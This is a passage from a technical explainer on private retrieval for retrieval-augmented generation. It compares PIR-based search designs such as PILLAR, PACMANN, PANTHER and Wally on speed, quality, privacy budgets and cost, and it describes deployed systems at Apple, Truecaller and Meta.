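PILLAR-Bin loses quality when it cuts the lists to fit the rows. The list for "dolutegravir" may fit, but "take" appears in so many passages that the server has to leave out nearly all of them. There are also fewer rows than words, so several words may share a row, which leaves less room for each. The server fills a shared row with the best passage for each word, then the second best for each, and so on. In a test with one million rows, raising the number of passages per row from 250 to 2,500 increased the MRR@10 from 0.145 to 0.222, and quality was still rising at the largest size. But larger rows take longer to send and make the table very large, because each passage's embedding appears in the rows for many words.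 For some configurations with more than 1,500 passages per row, Nguyen and colleagues needed a machine with a terabyte of memory.

PILLAR-Tree uses all the words in the question together before it discards anything. The server groups similar passages into blocks and arranges the blocks in a tree. Each branch stores, for every word, the highest score that any passage on the branch gets for that word. The sum of these scores over the question's words is an upper limit on the score of any passage on the branch.

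Suppose the numbers for "dolutegravir" and "wort" are 9 and 0 on one branch, and 7 and 6 on another. The limits are 9 and 13, so the second branch looks better. But the 7 and the 6 may come from different passages, and the branch might then contain nothing about taking both. The client therefore keeps many branches at each level, between 50 and 400 in the tests on MS MARCO. It starts at the top of the tree. In each round, it uses PIR to fetch the numbers for its words, keeps the branches with the highest limits and moves down one level. At the bottom, it fetches the embeddings of the remaining passages and uses them to rank the passages.

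The client keeps a fixed number of branches, so it may discard one that leads to the best passage. It must also fix the number of words, and the least resource-intensive configuration that Nguyen and colleagues selected for MS MARCO uses only two. For the patient's question, those might be "dolutegravir" and "wort", but poorly chosen words would ruin the search.

Most of the numbers in the tree would be zero, because most words don't appear on most branches. To save space, the server stores only the nonzero ones, in a hash table where each can be in either of two places. The client has to check both, which doubles the number of PIR requests. A search makes between 472 and 28,352 requests in the five configurations selected for MS MARCO, but sends them in a few large batches.

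Both versions of PILLAR can also miss a passage that contains none of the words in the question, however close its meaning. The client may still receive the embedding of such a passage if the server has stored it with others that match, but this isn't guaranteed. A passage that refers to St John's wort only as *Hypericum* and to dolutegravir only as an "integrase inhibitor" could be missed.

### Speed and quality on the same passages

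Nguyen and colleagues compared PILLAR with PACMANN on the 8.8 million MS MARCO passages, using 6,980 questions and the same 192-dimensional embeddings. They simulated a network with a 50-millisecond round trip and 400 megabits a second of bandwidth. Their fastest result for PILLAR-Bin was 0.098 seconds, compared with 0.293 seconds for PACMANN. Two round trips would take at least 0.1 seconds, so the PILLAR-Bin time can't include a second one to fetch the text.

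The fastest configurations are not the ones that find the best passages:

| Configuration | Time per query | MRR@10 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PILLAR-Bin, 250 passages per row | 0.098 s | 0.145 | 23% |
| PILLAR-Bin, 1,500 passages per row | 0.334 s | 0.207 | 35% |
| PILLAR-Bin, 2,500 passages per row | 0.523 s | 0.222 | 37% |
| PACMANN, 5 steps | 0.293 s | 0.189 | 33% |
| PACMANN, 15 steps | 0.853 s | 0.280 | 50% |
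| PACMANN, 20 steps | 1.157 s | 0.299 | 53% |
| PACMANN, 30 steps | 1.727 s | 0.307 | 54% |

Nguyen and colleagues describe the two fastest configurations as comparable in quality, but PILLAR-Bin's MRR is almost a quarter lower. At about a third of a second, PILLAR-Bin is slightly better than PACMANN. With more time, PACMANN is much better, and no PILLAR-Bin configuration in the table comes close to its best results.

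The PACMANN rows also show how much search quality depends on the step limit. After five steps, many searches are still far from the right passage. After 30, PACMANN scores almost as well as a non-private search of the same embeddings, so using the graph loses very little quality. Each extra step adds almost 60 milliseconds, mostly for the round trip, so a server close to the user would allow more steps in the same time.

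PILLAR-Tree offers the best combination of speed and quality. Nguyen and colleagues report an MRR@10 of 0.248 for the fastest of its five selected configurations and 0.318 for the slowest. A table in their appendix gives 0.183 for the configuration with the fewest PIR requests and 0.321 for the one with the most, so the lower figure in particular is uncertain. Among the selected configurations that take less than a second, PILLAR-Tree scores highest on every measure. Its best scores slightly exceed the 0.31 of the non-private embedding search, presumably because the keyword filter removes passages on other subjects that have similar embeddings. A non-private search that also uses keywords would be a fairer standard, but the paper's main comparison is with PACMANN alone.

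However, PILLAR-Tree needs more client storage. Its best configurations use more than 4.2 gigabytes, while PACMANN comes close to its best quality with less than 2.1. Amora uses 476 megabytes and would suit a phone better than either, but its times and scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table because its test used different embeddings and a different machine.

The differences are smaller on SciFact, a collection of 5,183 scientific documents. The best MRR@10 was 0.635 for PILLAR-Bin and 0.643 for PACMANN, and both took about half a second. The queries are scientific claims full of rare terms, which suit keyword search. A library of drug leaflets may behave more like SciFact than MS MARCO, but a collection the size of SciFact is small enough to download.

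### What a missed passage does to the answer

Rank matters less in RAG than in search results read by a person, because a language model reads every passage in its prompt. It matters more whether the right passage is retrieved at all. The fastest PILLAR-Bin configuration retrieves it for 23% of questions, and the best PACMANN configuration does so for 54%. The true rates of useful results are probably higher, because other passages may answer a question just as well as the one people marked as right.

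Nguyen and colleagues also tested answer quality. For 100 questions per collection, they gave the retrieved passages to a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and had a larger model, Llama-3-70B, grade its answers. One grade, answer relevancy, measures whether the answer addresses the question. On MS MARCO, PILLAR-Tree scored 0.75, while the PACMANN configuration that retrieved the best passages scored 0.72 and took more than twice as long. With only 100 questions, the 0.03 difference could easily be due to chance.

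The grades also can't show whether an answer is correct. Relevancy doesn't measure whether the search found the right passage, and the other grade, faithfulness, measures only whether the retrieved passages support the answer's claims. Suppose the search misses the dolutegravir leaflet and returns one about St John's wort and the contraceptive pill. The model could write an answer about St John's wort and drug interactions that the retrieved leaflet supports, and it might score well on both grades without telling the patient that the remedy can weaken their HIV treatment.

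A good model might report that none of the passages mentions dolutegravir. In an ordinary system, the client could then search again with different words, but in a private one the server would see that there had been a second search and could infer that the first had failed. To hide this, the client would have to run two searches for every question, even when the first had found the right passage.

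## Proprietary corpora, and designs that reveal a little to run faster

PACMANN streams the whole corpus to every client, and PIR-RAG sends a whole cluster to answer one question. A publisher that sells clinical reference articles would be giving its product away with either design, so it needs symmetric PIR, which limits clients to the documents they are entitled to.

Symmetric PIR is closely related to oblivious transfer, in which a sender holds several messages and a receiver chooses some of them. The receiver learns nothing about the other messages, and the sender doesn't learn which ones the receiver chose. Symmetric PIR also requires the two sides to exchange much less data than the whole database.

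### Opening some of the locked documents

*RemoteRAG* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple protocol that lets a client open *k* of *K* locked documents. Both sides know a prime *p* and a base number *g*, and do all arithmetic modulo *p*.

1. The owner picks a secret number *a* and sends the client *A* = *g*ᵃ.
2. For each document, the client picks a random number *b*. It sends *g*ᵇ for a document it wants and *A* × *g*ᵇ for one it doesn't.
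3. The owner raises each number it receives to the power *a* and turns the result into a key. It locks each document with its own key and sends them all.
4. For each document it wants, the client computes *A*ᵇ, which gives the same key because (*g*ᵇ)ᵃ = (*g*ᵃ)ᵇ.

Suppose *p* is 23, *g* is 5 and the owner's secret is 6. Then *A* is the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23, which is 8. The client wants the second of three documents.

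| Document | Client's random number | Number sent | Owner's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 × 5³, which leaves 11 | 9 |
| 2 | 15 | 5¹⁵, which leaves 19 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 × 5⁷, which leaves 21 | 18 |

The client computes 8¹⁵, which leaves a remainder of 2, and opens document 2. The keys to the other documents contain an extra factor of *A*ᵃ, which the client can't compute without the owner's secret. With a prime this small, the client could guess the secret, so real systems use far larger numbers. The owner sees three random-looking numbers and can't tell which one lacks the factor *A*.

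However, this protocol limits only honest clients to *k* documents. A dishonest client could leave out the factor *A* every time and open every document without the owner noticing. The original protocol, by Tung Chou and Claudio Orlandi, prevents this by having the client send a single number, *A*ᶜ × *g*ᵇ, where *c* is the index of the document it wants. To make the key for document *j*, the owner first divides this number by *A*ʲ. The factors of *A* cancel only when *j* equals *c*, so the client can open just one document. The owner can run the protocol *k* times to sell *k* documents.

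The owner still has to send every locked document, which comes to 4 gigabytes for a million 4-kilobyte passages. One way to reduce this is to use oblivious transfer only for the keys, which are about 16 bytes each, and let the client fetch the locked document with ordinary PIR. Another is to narrow the choice to a shortlist first.

### Hiding everything from both sides

Searching by meaning can expose a proprietary corpus in other ways. Tiptoe publishes the centroid of every cluster and gives the client a score for every document in the cluster the client chose. Even the cluster numbers can reveal which contents are similar, for example when a search returns clusters 1 and 2 together.

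Li, Huang and colleagues, in *PANTHER*, describe a single-server system that hides all of this. The two sides hold each intermediate result as a pair of random-looking numbers that add up to the real value, so neither can read it alone. A query has four stages:

1. The client sends its embedding encrypted, and the server computes the distance to every centroid.
2. The two sides jointly find the nearest clusters. For part of this they use a garbled circuit, in which one side encrypts the steps of a calculation so that the other can carry them out without seeing the values.
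3. The server has already shuffled the cluster numbers, and does so again for every query. The client can therefore learn the shuffled numbers of the nearest clusters, which tell it nothing, and use PIR to fetch those clusters. The contents also arrive split between the two sides.
4. The two sides compute the distance to each document and find the nearest ones. The client learns only their record numbers.

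On 10 million image descriptors, Li and colleagues report 23 seconds and 318 megabytes per query over a simulated long-distance connection, or 7 seconds over a fast local network. The best earlier single-server design needed 5.5 gigabytes per query. The client and the server each used 64 processor threads, more than most patients' home computers have. Preco answered queries on the same collection in about 6 seconds, but it needs two non-colluding servers. According to *Efficient Privacy-Preserving High-Dimensional Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2026), Preco limits what the client learns about the database beyond the answer to its query, but does not hide all of it.

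PANTHER's test vectors had only 50 to 128 numbers each, while text embeddings often have 768 or more. Hua and colleagues ran PANTHER on 768-number text embeddings over a 1-gigabit connection, tuning it to find about 99% of the documents that an ordinary search would. A query took 8.1 seconds with 25,657 documents and 20.4 seconds with 382,545. With a million passages, PANTHER ran out of memory on a machine with 256 gigabytes. This was partly due to the accuracy target, which required fetching 1,280 of the 8,074 clusters even for the smallest collection. In their own tests, Li and colleagues accepted finding about nine of the ten nearest neighbours.

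### A shortlist from a blurred query

Hua and colleagues make search over a proprietary corpus much faster by letting the owner see a blurred version of the query. The owner uses it to draw up a shortlist, and the slow cryptography then covers only the shortlist.

In advance, the owner computes two representations of each document: an ordinary embedding and a code of 256 bits. A model trained for the purpose produces the codes so that documents on similar subjects differ in few bits. The owner also locks each document with its own key. A query then goes as follows:

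1. The client computes 256 numbers for its question and treats them as a direction in space. It picks a random direction nearby, keeps only the plus and minus signs, and sends the resulting 256-bit code.
2. The owner compares this code with every document's code and shortlists the documents that differ in the fewest bits. This takes under 3 milliseconds for a million documents. It starts sending the shortlisted documents, still locked.
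3. The client encrypts the question's exact embedding and sends it.
4. The owner computes an encrypted similarity score for each document on the shortlist.
5. The client decrypts the scores and chooses the best few documents, usually between three and ten.
6. The client gets the keys to those documents by oblivious transfer, using a version that limits it to the agreed number even if it cheats.

One example is the question "Who made the poppies at Tower of London?" After randomisation, the closest matches were passages about 10 Downing Street, Anzac Day and the Eiffel Tower, and the passage with the answer ranked 1,439th of 3,000. Encrypted scoring moved it to fifth, so the client could open it.

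Hua and colleagues report that this adds 0.38 seconds, or 6.5%, to a RAG query over 2.68 million passages on a 10-gigabit connection. That figure is for a shortlist of 2,000 and a privacy budget of 64, and it combines stages that they timed separately. With these settings, search quality in their tests averaged 99.4% of that of an ordinary search. The 6.5% increase is small mainly because the language model took 5.7 seconds to write its 128-token answer. The search itself became about 40 times slower than an unprotected search, which took 9 milliseconds. On a 100-megabit connection, a search with this shortlist takes 0.83 seconds and transfers 9.4 megabytes, which is still practical for a home user.

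The owner's documents are well protected within a single query, but a client can collect more with each new one. The owner therefore needs accounts, quotas, and a limit on how often a client can get a score for the same document. Each score is one linear equation in the 768 unknown numbers of the document's embedding, so 768 independent queries would be enough to solve for it. The client could then use embedding inversion to recover much of the text without paying. Someone with many fake accounts could get around the quotas.

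### What a privacy budget of 64 permits

Differential privacy is a measured limit on how much a randomised message can reveal about the input behind it. In its basic form, no message may be more than *e*^ε times as likely for one input as for another, where ε is the privacy budget. A smaller budget means more privacy. Metric differential privacy lets the limit grow with the distance between the two inputs. If *u* and *u*′ are the directions for two questions and *M* is the randomised code, then for any set *S* of possible codes,

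Pr[*M*(*u*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^(κ*d*(*u*, *u*′)) × Pr[*M*(*u*′) ∈ *S*],

where *d* is the straight-line distance between the directions and κ sets the strength of the noise.

Hua and colleagues define the budget as the exponent for two questions whose codes differ in one bit, which puts their directions 0.125 apart. A budget of 64 therefore means κ is 64/0.125, or 512. For those two questions, the guarantee allows a code to be *e*⁶⁴ (about 6 × 10²⁷) times as likely under one as under the other. Even if the owner started a trillion times more confident in the wrong question, one code could reverse its opinion. As a formal guarantee, this is close to worthless. A budget of 0.1 would allow a factor of only 1.1.

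The actual noise protects better than the worst case suggests. It typically turns the direction by about 39 degrees, while changing one bit of the question turns it by about 7. The formula for the noise implies that a typical noisy direction is about 23 times as likely under the true question as under one that differs in one bit, and keeping only the signs weakens this evidence further. But the factor grows quickly as questions differ in more bits, typically reaching about 40 trillion at ten bits.

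The design therefore obscures details but leaves topics distinguishable. Any design that uses a shortlist has this limitation, because questions on different topics need different documents. Hua and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also measured how well an attacker could infer three properties of a text from what the client sends. The scores run from 0 to 1, and the last row shows roughly what guessing would achieve.

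| What the client sends | Topic (4 options) | Sentiment (2 options) | Author (50 options) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embedding | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Code without noise | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Code with a budget of 64 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Code with a budget of 16 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| Code with a budget of 8 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| Guessing | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

At a budget of 64, the attacker identifies the topic almost as well as from the full embedding, but reconstructing the text is much harder. The inversion attack that succeeded on 92% of ordinary embeddings succeeded on 59% of codes without noise and 25% of codes with a budget of 64.

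Smaller budgets hide more but reduce search quality. With a budget of 8 and a shortlist of 3,000, quality on the 2.68 million passages fell from 0.585 to 0.104. A budget of 32 with a shortlist of 10,000 kept 98% of the quality, but each query took 3.9 seconds on a 100-megabit connection. That budget would still permit a factor of *e*³², or about 80 trillion, for a one-bit difference.

How much a shortlist reveals also depends on the size of the corpus. In a library of 25,000 documents, a shortlist of 2,000 is 8% of the collection and might cover infectious diseases in general. In a library of five million, it is 0.04% and might consist almost entirely of papers on one class of HIV drug.

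### How the losses add up

Privacy losses add up over queries. Under the formal guarantee, ten queries with a budget of 64 each have a combined budget of 640. Typical evidence accumulates in the same way. If a patient asks ten differently worded questions that all depend on the same one-bit detail, the owner can in effect average away the noise, and the typical factor of 23 becomes 23¹⁰, or about 40 trillion.

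Hua and colleagues have the client save each code and reuse it if the user repeats a question exactly, so repetition reveals nothing new. For other questions, the client can set a total budget and stop searching when it runs out. A budget that protects a patient with a chronic illness might run out quickly, because the patient keeps returning to the same few subjects.

The quotas make this worse because the owner must know which account sent each query to enforce them, and it can then combine all the codes from that account. Without accounts, the owner would find it much harder to combine a client's codes, but it couldn't easily stop a client from copying the corpus a few documents at a time.

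### Three other compromises

RemoteRAG, the system that Cheng and colleagues built around their transfer protocol, also uses a shortlist. The client adds noise to the query's ordinary embedding and sends it to the server, which finds the documents closest to the noisy version and scores only those under encryption. On a million documents, this took 0.67 seconds and 47 kilobytes, compared with 2.7 hours and 1.4 gigabytes for scoring and transferring the whole collection under encryption.

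The noise in that test was small, with a length of 0.03 for embeddings of length 1. It reduced the similarity of vec2text's reconstructions to the original text from about 50 out of 100 to about 30. Noise of 0.2 reduced the score to about 10, but made the shortlist impractically long. RemoteRAG took 7.2 seconds on a million passages in a test by Hua and colleagues, probably in large part because they used more noise and needed an average shortlist of about 2,200 instead of 160.

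RemoteRAG also has a weakness in its last step. The client can skip oblivious transfer and openly request its chosen documents if their average embedding is no closer to the question than the noise allows. This test covers only what the owner could learn from the embeddings, but the owner can also read the title of any document the client openly requests, such as the dolutegravir leaflet.

*Wally* (Asi, Boemer and colleagues, 2024), a system developed at Apple, instead hides who is asking. Like Tiptoe, it works on clusters, but the client openly names the cluster it wants, so the server has to score only that cluster, using an encrypted embedding. Each client sends its queries through an anonymising service at random times within a fixed period, and adds a few fake queries for random clusters. The server sees how many queries each cluster received, but not who sent them or which were real.

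With 500,000 queries in a batch, Asi and colleagues achieve a budget of 0.1, which means one person's participation changes the probability of any outcome by at most about 11%, apart from a failure probability of about one in 67 million. This takes only one or two fake queries per real one, because every client's fake queries help protect all the other clients. The server can handle 7 to 29 times as many queries as with Tiptoe. Budgets add up here too, so someone who took part once a day for 100 days would have a total budget of up to 10, which allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of about 22,000.

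Wally needs many users and an anonymising service that doesn't collude with the server. Asi and colleagues suggest using it to add information to photos in the background, where nobody is waiting for a reply. It suits public corpora better than paid ones because it publishes the centroids and gives clients scores for whole clusters. A publisher would also need a way to check that an anonymous client had paid.

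These systems all leave the documents readable to whoever runs the server. *PRAG* (2026), a design that encrypts both documents and queries, lists this as a limitation of RemoteRAG. The exposure matters to a hospital that rents storage for its own records. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption* (Ye, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses that case. The user multiplies each embedding by a secret number *s* and adds a limited amount of noise before uploading it, then does the same to each query. If one document is closer to the query than another by more than a margin β, it remains closer after encryption, so the cloud can search without the key.

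This method is fast but reveals a lot. Ye and colleagues add more noise to stored documents than to queries, to stop the cloud from comparing documents with one another. But their formulas still preserve the order of distances between documents when those distances differ by more than 1.5β, so the cloud could group files by subject. If the embedding model produces vectors of length 1, as many do, the cloud could also estimate *s* from the length of the encrypted vectors and divide it out, leaving only the noise to protect the text. The cloud can also see which encrypted files match each query.

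| Design | Intended corpus | What the server's operator learns | What the user learns besides the chosen documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| PANTHER | Proprietary | Nothing about the content of the query | Nothing, if both sides follow the protocol |
| Hua and colleagues | Proprietary | The account, a blurred code and the shortlist | Scores for the shortlist |
| RemoteRAG | Hosted by a cloud service | A noisy embedding, the shortlist and sometimes the chosen documents | Scores for the shortlist |
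| Wally | Public | Noisy counts of queries per cluster, without accounts | Centroids, and scores for whole clusters |
| Distance-preserving encryption | The user's own files | Approximate distances, and which files match | Not applicable |

### Is a leaked topic a failure or a safety signal?

A shortlist full of HIV leaflets already reveals the secret of the patient asking about dolutegravir. But a design that leaks topics and hides details may give enough privacy to a battery company searching a patent library, because everyone knows the company works on batteries and its secret is the compound it is investigating.

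The same leak could help an owner look for misuse. In the design by Hua and colleagues, the owner could notice an account whose shortlists repeatedly concern ways to make a virus more transmissible. This signal is hard to fake because, although the protocol doesn't check that the code matches the encrypted question, a client that sent a code for gardening would get a shortlist of gardening documents and could open nothing else. The leak accumulates over repeated queries, which harms ordinary users' privacy but would also strengthen the evidence against a persistent attacker.

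The leak gives the owner a usable but weak safety signal, because a topic reveals little about intent and a vaccine researcher might produce the same shortlists as an attacker. It is also a privacy failure, because an owner that can pick out accounts interested in viruses can use the same records to list everyone who has asked about HIV. Wally avoids this by removing the accounts, but its operator could then see only that interest in a cluster had risen, not which users were responsible.

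## What a private query costs on a realistic corpus

Published tests of private search use different corpora, machines and networks, so it is hard to tell from them what resources one query would need. Suppose a medical library wants to offer private search over 8.8 million passages, about as many as in the MS MARCO passage collection. Each passage has an embedding of 768 one-byte numbers, so the embeddings total 6.8 gigabytes. If the average passage is 1 kilobyte, or about 170 words, the text adds 8.8 gigabytes.

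Suppose also that a cloud company charges $0.05 an hour for a processor core, $0.09 for each gigabyte it sends to users, and nothing for data it receives. These are round prices, and a large customer would probably pay less.

### Pricing one question

The client first has to find the best passages, and it could use Tiptoe's encrypted scoring to do this. At SimplePIR's speed of about 10 gigabytes a second, one core would process the embeddings in 0.7 seconds.

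That is too optimistic. SimplePIR's entries are numbers below about 700, but a score is the sum of 768 products of one-byte numbers and can exceed 12 million, so the server has to calculate with 64-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. It also does extra work so that the client doesn't have to download a hint. Henzinger and colleagues measured 145 core-seconds for a complete Tiptoe search of 360 million pages, with 192 numbers per page. The medical library has about a tenth as many numbers in total, so a search should take about 14 core-seconds if the work shrinks in proportion.

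The traffic depends on how the library groups its passages. The client sends 768 numbers for each cluster and receives one score for each passage in the cluster it chose. With 107 clusters of about 82,000 passages each, that is 0.66 megabytes in each direction. However, the hint would take up 8 kilobytes per score, or about 670 megabytes in total. Tiptoe avoids the hint, but this raises the traffic to about 34 megabytes up and 9 megabytes down, most of which the client and server can exchange before the user types anything.

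The client then fetches the text of five passages. YPIR needs no hint and processes about 2 gigabytes a second per core, so one pass over the text takes 4.4 core-seconds. Five requests, each covering a fifth of the corpus, add about 3 megabytes of upload and 0.6 megabytes of download.

One question therefore takes about 19 core-seconds, which costs $0.0003, and sending the client 10 megabytes costs $0.0009, for a total of about a tenth of a cent. Newer designs could reduce that. Amora, for example, exchanged 7.5 megabytes per search of a corpus this size, not counting the text.

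### A corpus a hundred times larger

With 880 million passages, the server has a hundred times as much data to process. Traffic grows much less, because the best number of clusters and the number of passages per cluster both grow with the square root of the corpus size.

| | 8.8 million passages | 880 million passages |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings and text | 15.6 GB | 1.6 TB |
| Server time per question | 19 core-seconds | 1,900 core-seconds |
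| Upload per question | 37 MB | about 55 MB |
| Download per question | 10 MB | about 90 MB |
| Computing cost per 1,000 questions | $0.26 | $26 |
| Bandwidth cost per 1,000 questions | $0.90 | $8 |

Computation now accounts for most of the cost. The library would need 1,900 cores to finish the server's work for a single query in one second. It would also have to keep 1.6 terabytes in memory.

### Compared with an ordinary search and a model's answer

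An ordinary search might read the embeddings of a thousand passages, less than a megabyte in total. Hua and colleagues measured 9 milliseconds for an unprotected search of 2.68 million passages. If an ordinary search of the medical library used one core for 10 milliseconds, a private search would need about 1,900 times as much computing.

A private query can cost many times more than an ordinary one and still be affordable, because an ordinary query costs so little. Dauterman and Corrigan-Gibbs make this argument for private web browsing in *Lightweb*. Their design uses hundreds of core-seconds to load one page, but they estimate that the whole system would cost about as much as a Netflix membership.

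Nineteen cores could do the private search in about a second, which is tolerable next to the 5.7 seconds a 32-billion-parameter model took to write a short answer in tests by Hua and colleagues. A slow home connection adds a longer delay, because uploading 33 megabytes at 20 megabits a second takes 13 seconds. If the client uploads those in advance, the remaining 4 megabytes take less than two seconds.

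If a graphics processor rents for $2 an hour and works on only one answer at a time, those 5.7 seconds cost 0.3 cents. Model hosts usually answer many users at once, so the real cost of generating an answer may be closer to that of private retrieval, a tenth of a cent. For the larger corpus, retrieval would cost more than 3 cents and be by far the most expensive step.

### Agents and batches

An agent, meaning a language model that works through a task in many steps, may search dozens of times before it finishes. Fifty private searches of the 8.8 million passages would use about 16 minutes of processor time, transfer about 2.4 gigabytes and cost about 6 cents. Fifty private searches of the larger corpus would transfer 7 gigabytes and cost about $1.70.

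An agent often can't send its searches together because it chooses each one after reading the results of the last. The server can still answer searches from different agents in one scan. In Menon and Wu's tests, a batch of four reduced the server time per query by only a quarter to a third, because the server still has to do separate arithmetic for each query. This kind of batching doesn't reduce the traffic.

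A client that knows in advance that it will need many records can use less bandwidth. *PrivateFetch*, a design for delivering advertisements privately, fetches 30 records from a database of more than a million with only 192 kilobytes of traffic, but takes 40 seconds. This trade-off could suit an agent collecting material in the background.

Wally avoids most of the arithmetic by hiding each user's queries in a large batch. On 3.2 million documents, Asi and colleagues report 25,974 queries a second on 10,000 cores, or about 0.4 core-seconds per query, with 0.56 megabytes of traffic. Their figure for Tiptoe, 909 queries a second or 11 core-seconds per query, comes from a simulation. The time that Henzinger and colleagues measured for Tiptoe would scale down to about 1.3 core-seconds. On that basis, Wally would need about a third as much computing as Tiptoe, instead of less than a twentieth.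 If the client searched five clusters to get better results, Wally would lose its computing advantage but still use far less bandwidth.

Larger batches reduce Wally's computing and traffic per query because each user adds fewer fake queries. With 100 million entries, going from 100,000 to 500,000 users per batch cut computing from about 21 to 7 core-seconds per query and traffic from 16 to 4 megabytes. However, a batch of 500,000 users takes six minutes, so an agent that needs one result before choosing its next search would spend most of its time waiting.

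### When to send the whole corpus

If the library's content is public, a client can download all 15.6 gigabytes once and search them locally. Each private query transfers about 47 megabytes, so downloading the library uses less traffic after about 330 queries. An agent that searches fifty times per task reaches that number in seven tasks.

Updates raise the break-even point. If 1% of the corpus changes each week, a year of updates adds 8 gigabytes to the download, and the client must ask roughly 500 questions that year, or ten a week, before downloading uses less traffic than private queries. A protocol that uses less traffic per question also raises the break-even point. Amora would need roughly 12 megabytes per question with the text included, which would put the break-even point at 1,300 questions without updates.

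The library's break-even point is different because it pays nothing for uploads. Sending the whole corpus costs it $1.40, the same as answering 1,200 private questions.

For 880 million passages, the break-even point is about 11,000 questions, and the 1.6-terabyte download takes 35 hours at 100 megabits a second. Few individuals would want to download that much, but a company running agents could ask that many questions in about 220 tasks, and the data fits on one ordinary disk. Unlike PIR, searching locally also hides when and how often the company searches.

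PACMANN would save no bandwidth at setup, because the 26.4 gigabytes it transferred for 8.8 million passages are more than the library's entire corpus in compact form.

A client could also download only a compact index. The 256-bit codes that Hua and colleagues use take up 283 megabytes for this corpus. If the client searched the codes itself and used PIR only for the text, it would save about 43 megabytes per question, so after seven questions the savings would exceed the size of the download. The results might be worse, though, because Hua and colleagues designed the codes only for making a shortlist. Without exact scores, the client would have to fetch more passages and rank them itself.

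### Private retrieval already in use

Apple uses PIR to look up callers' names, the logos of businesses that send email, and web addresses that parental controls may block. Its Enhanced Visual Search feature, which labels landmarks in users' photos, searches by similarity instead. The phone computes an embedding of the part of the photo that may show a landmark, reduces it to 8-bit numbers and encrypts it. The phone also specifies which cluster to search. As in Wally, fake queries and a relay run by another company hide which cluster a particular user wanted. The server returns encrypted scores and landmark names, and the phone picks the best match.

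Apple states a privacy budget of 0.8 for a user's photo library, which allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of about 2.2. The published tests of Wally used a budget of 0.1.

Rishi and Mughees (2025), in *Apple’s Deployment of Homomorphic Encryption at Scale*, list requirements of tens of thousands of queries a second, less than a megabyte of traffic per query and a few megabytes of storage on the device. They ruled out sending the index to phones because it would need 1.2 gigabytes for 5 million entries and 120 gigabytes for 500 million. They report that Apple's encrypted features run on more than a billion devices, but they don't give the size of the landmark index or the cost of running it.

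Apple also lets other companies use its system. Truecaller, which identifies unknown callers, adopted it for iPhones in January 2025. Its earlier iPhone app could store only a limited list of the billions of numbers Truecaller can identify. *How We Made Truecaller Finally Work on iPhone* (Alnaqah, 2025) explains that the company splits its database into shards. The phone reveals which shard would contain the caller's number, then uses PIR to search within it. Smaller shards are faster to search but reveal more about the number. Apple's relay removes the user's network address, and single-use tokens prove that the request comes from a Truecaller user without showing which one.

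Every call triggers two lookups, one to decide whether to block it and one to identify the caller, so the server can't learn which of these features the user has turned on. Truecaller keeps the shards in memory, and Alnaqah calls a response in under 100 milliseconds a realistic goal. The company hasn't published its costs, but Gizchina's *Truecaller Brings (at last!) Real-Time Caller ID to iPhone Users* reports that Truecaller's product director called the process resource-intensive. Truecaller can afford more per lookup than a free service could. MacRumors' *Truecaller iOS Update Rolls Out Real-Time Caller ID Support* (2025) reports that it has about 750,000 iPhone subscribers and that prices start at $9.99 a month.

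Meta built a different system to warn Messenger users about dangerous links in encrypted chats. Meta's *How Advanced Browsing Protection Works in Messenger* (2026) describes a list of millions of websites, which changes too often and is too large to send to phones. Publishing it could also help attackers avoid it. The system works as follows:

1. The server sorts the listed addresses into buckets of similar size and gives the phone the rules for finding the right bucket.
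2. The phone disguises the link it wants to check and encrypts the bucket number. It sends both through a relay run by another company.
3. The server applies a secret key to the disguised link without seeing what it is. This produces a code that the phone can compare with the codes in the bucket.
4. A trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware that isolates running code from the machine's operator and can certify which code is running, decrypts the bucket number and fetches the bucket. It keeps moving the data around in memory so that the operator can't learn the bucket number from the access pattern.
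5. The phone checks whether the link's code is in the bucket.

Meta considered lattice-based PIR but judged that using it without buckets would be impractical at its scale. The phone user's privacy therefore depends partly on the trusted execution environment. As of March 2026, Meta had not released the material outside researchers would need to check the code running inside it. Meta gave no cost figures.

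No large RAG service is publicly known to use PIR. A smaller service, Tinfoil, offers AI chat with private web search, but it relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE) and a separate search company. Tinfoil can remove personal identifiers from a query before passing it on, but the search company can read the rest. Tinfoil (2026) warns that a court could compel both companies to help link users to queries by timing, and that its user base is small enough for this to work.

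Apple's Enhanced Visual Search, Truecaller's lookup and Meta's link check are also much less demanding than RAG, because they return a name, a label or a warning instead of several passages of text. All three search only one part of the data, so they avoid the full scan that makes up most of the work in the medical library's estimate.

### Which cost matters most

On a phone, storage and bandwidth are the main limits. The estimated 47 megabytes per question is almost fifty times what Apple's engineers allow, and the 265-megabyte embedding model that Tiptoe clients download far exceeds the engineers' storage limit.

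The running costs would be trivial for a company with a few thousand employees. Asking 10,000 questions a day of the smaller corpus would cost about $12 a day. The engineering would cost far more, because the company would need its own client software, a fixed schedule of messages and a way to rebuild the private index when documents change. Truecaller had to create a new server architecture and a separate database even though it could build on Apple's protocol and software.

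Computing matters most in a data centre that serves the public. Answering 10,000 private questions a second from the smaller corpus would occupy 190,000 cores and cost $9,500 an hour, while ordinary search would need about 100 cores. Graphics processors could reduce this cost. At SandwichPIR's published speed, one could scan the library's text in 18 milliseconds, at about a sixth of the cost on ordinary cores. But SandwichPIR only fetches records, and scoring embeddings takes about three-quarters of the computing in the estimate.

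## The model that reads the documents, and other places where the query escapes

After a private search of the medical library, the patient's client has five passages about St John's wort and HIV drugs. It still needs a language model to turn them into an answer. If it sends the question and the passages to a chatbot run by the library, the library can read everything that PIR hid. The passages alone would reveal the topic.

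### Who runs the model

| Where the model runs | What the corpus owner learns | What the model host learns |
|---|---|---|
| On the user's device | When and how often the user searches | There is no model host |
| At a separate company | When and how often the user searches | The question, the passages and the answer |
| At the corpus owner | Everything | Everything, as it is the same company |

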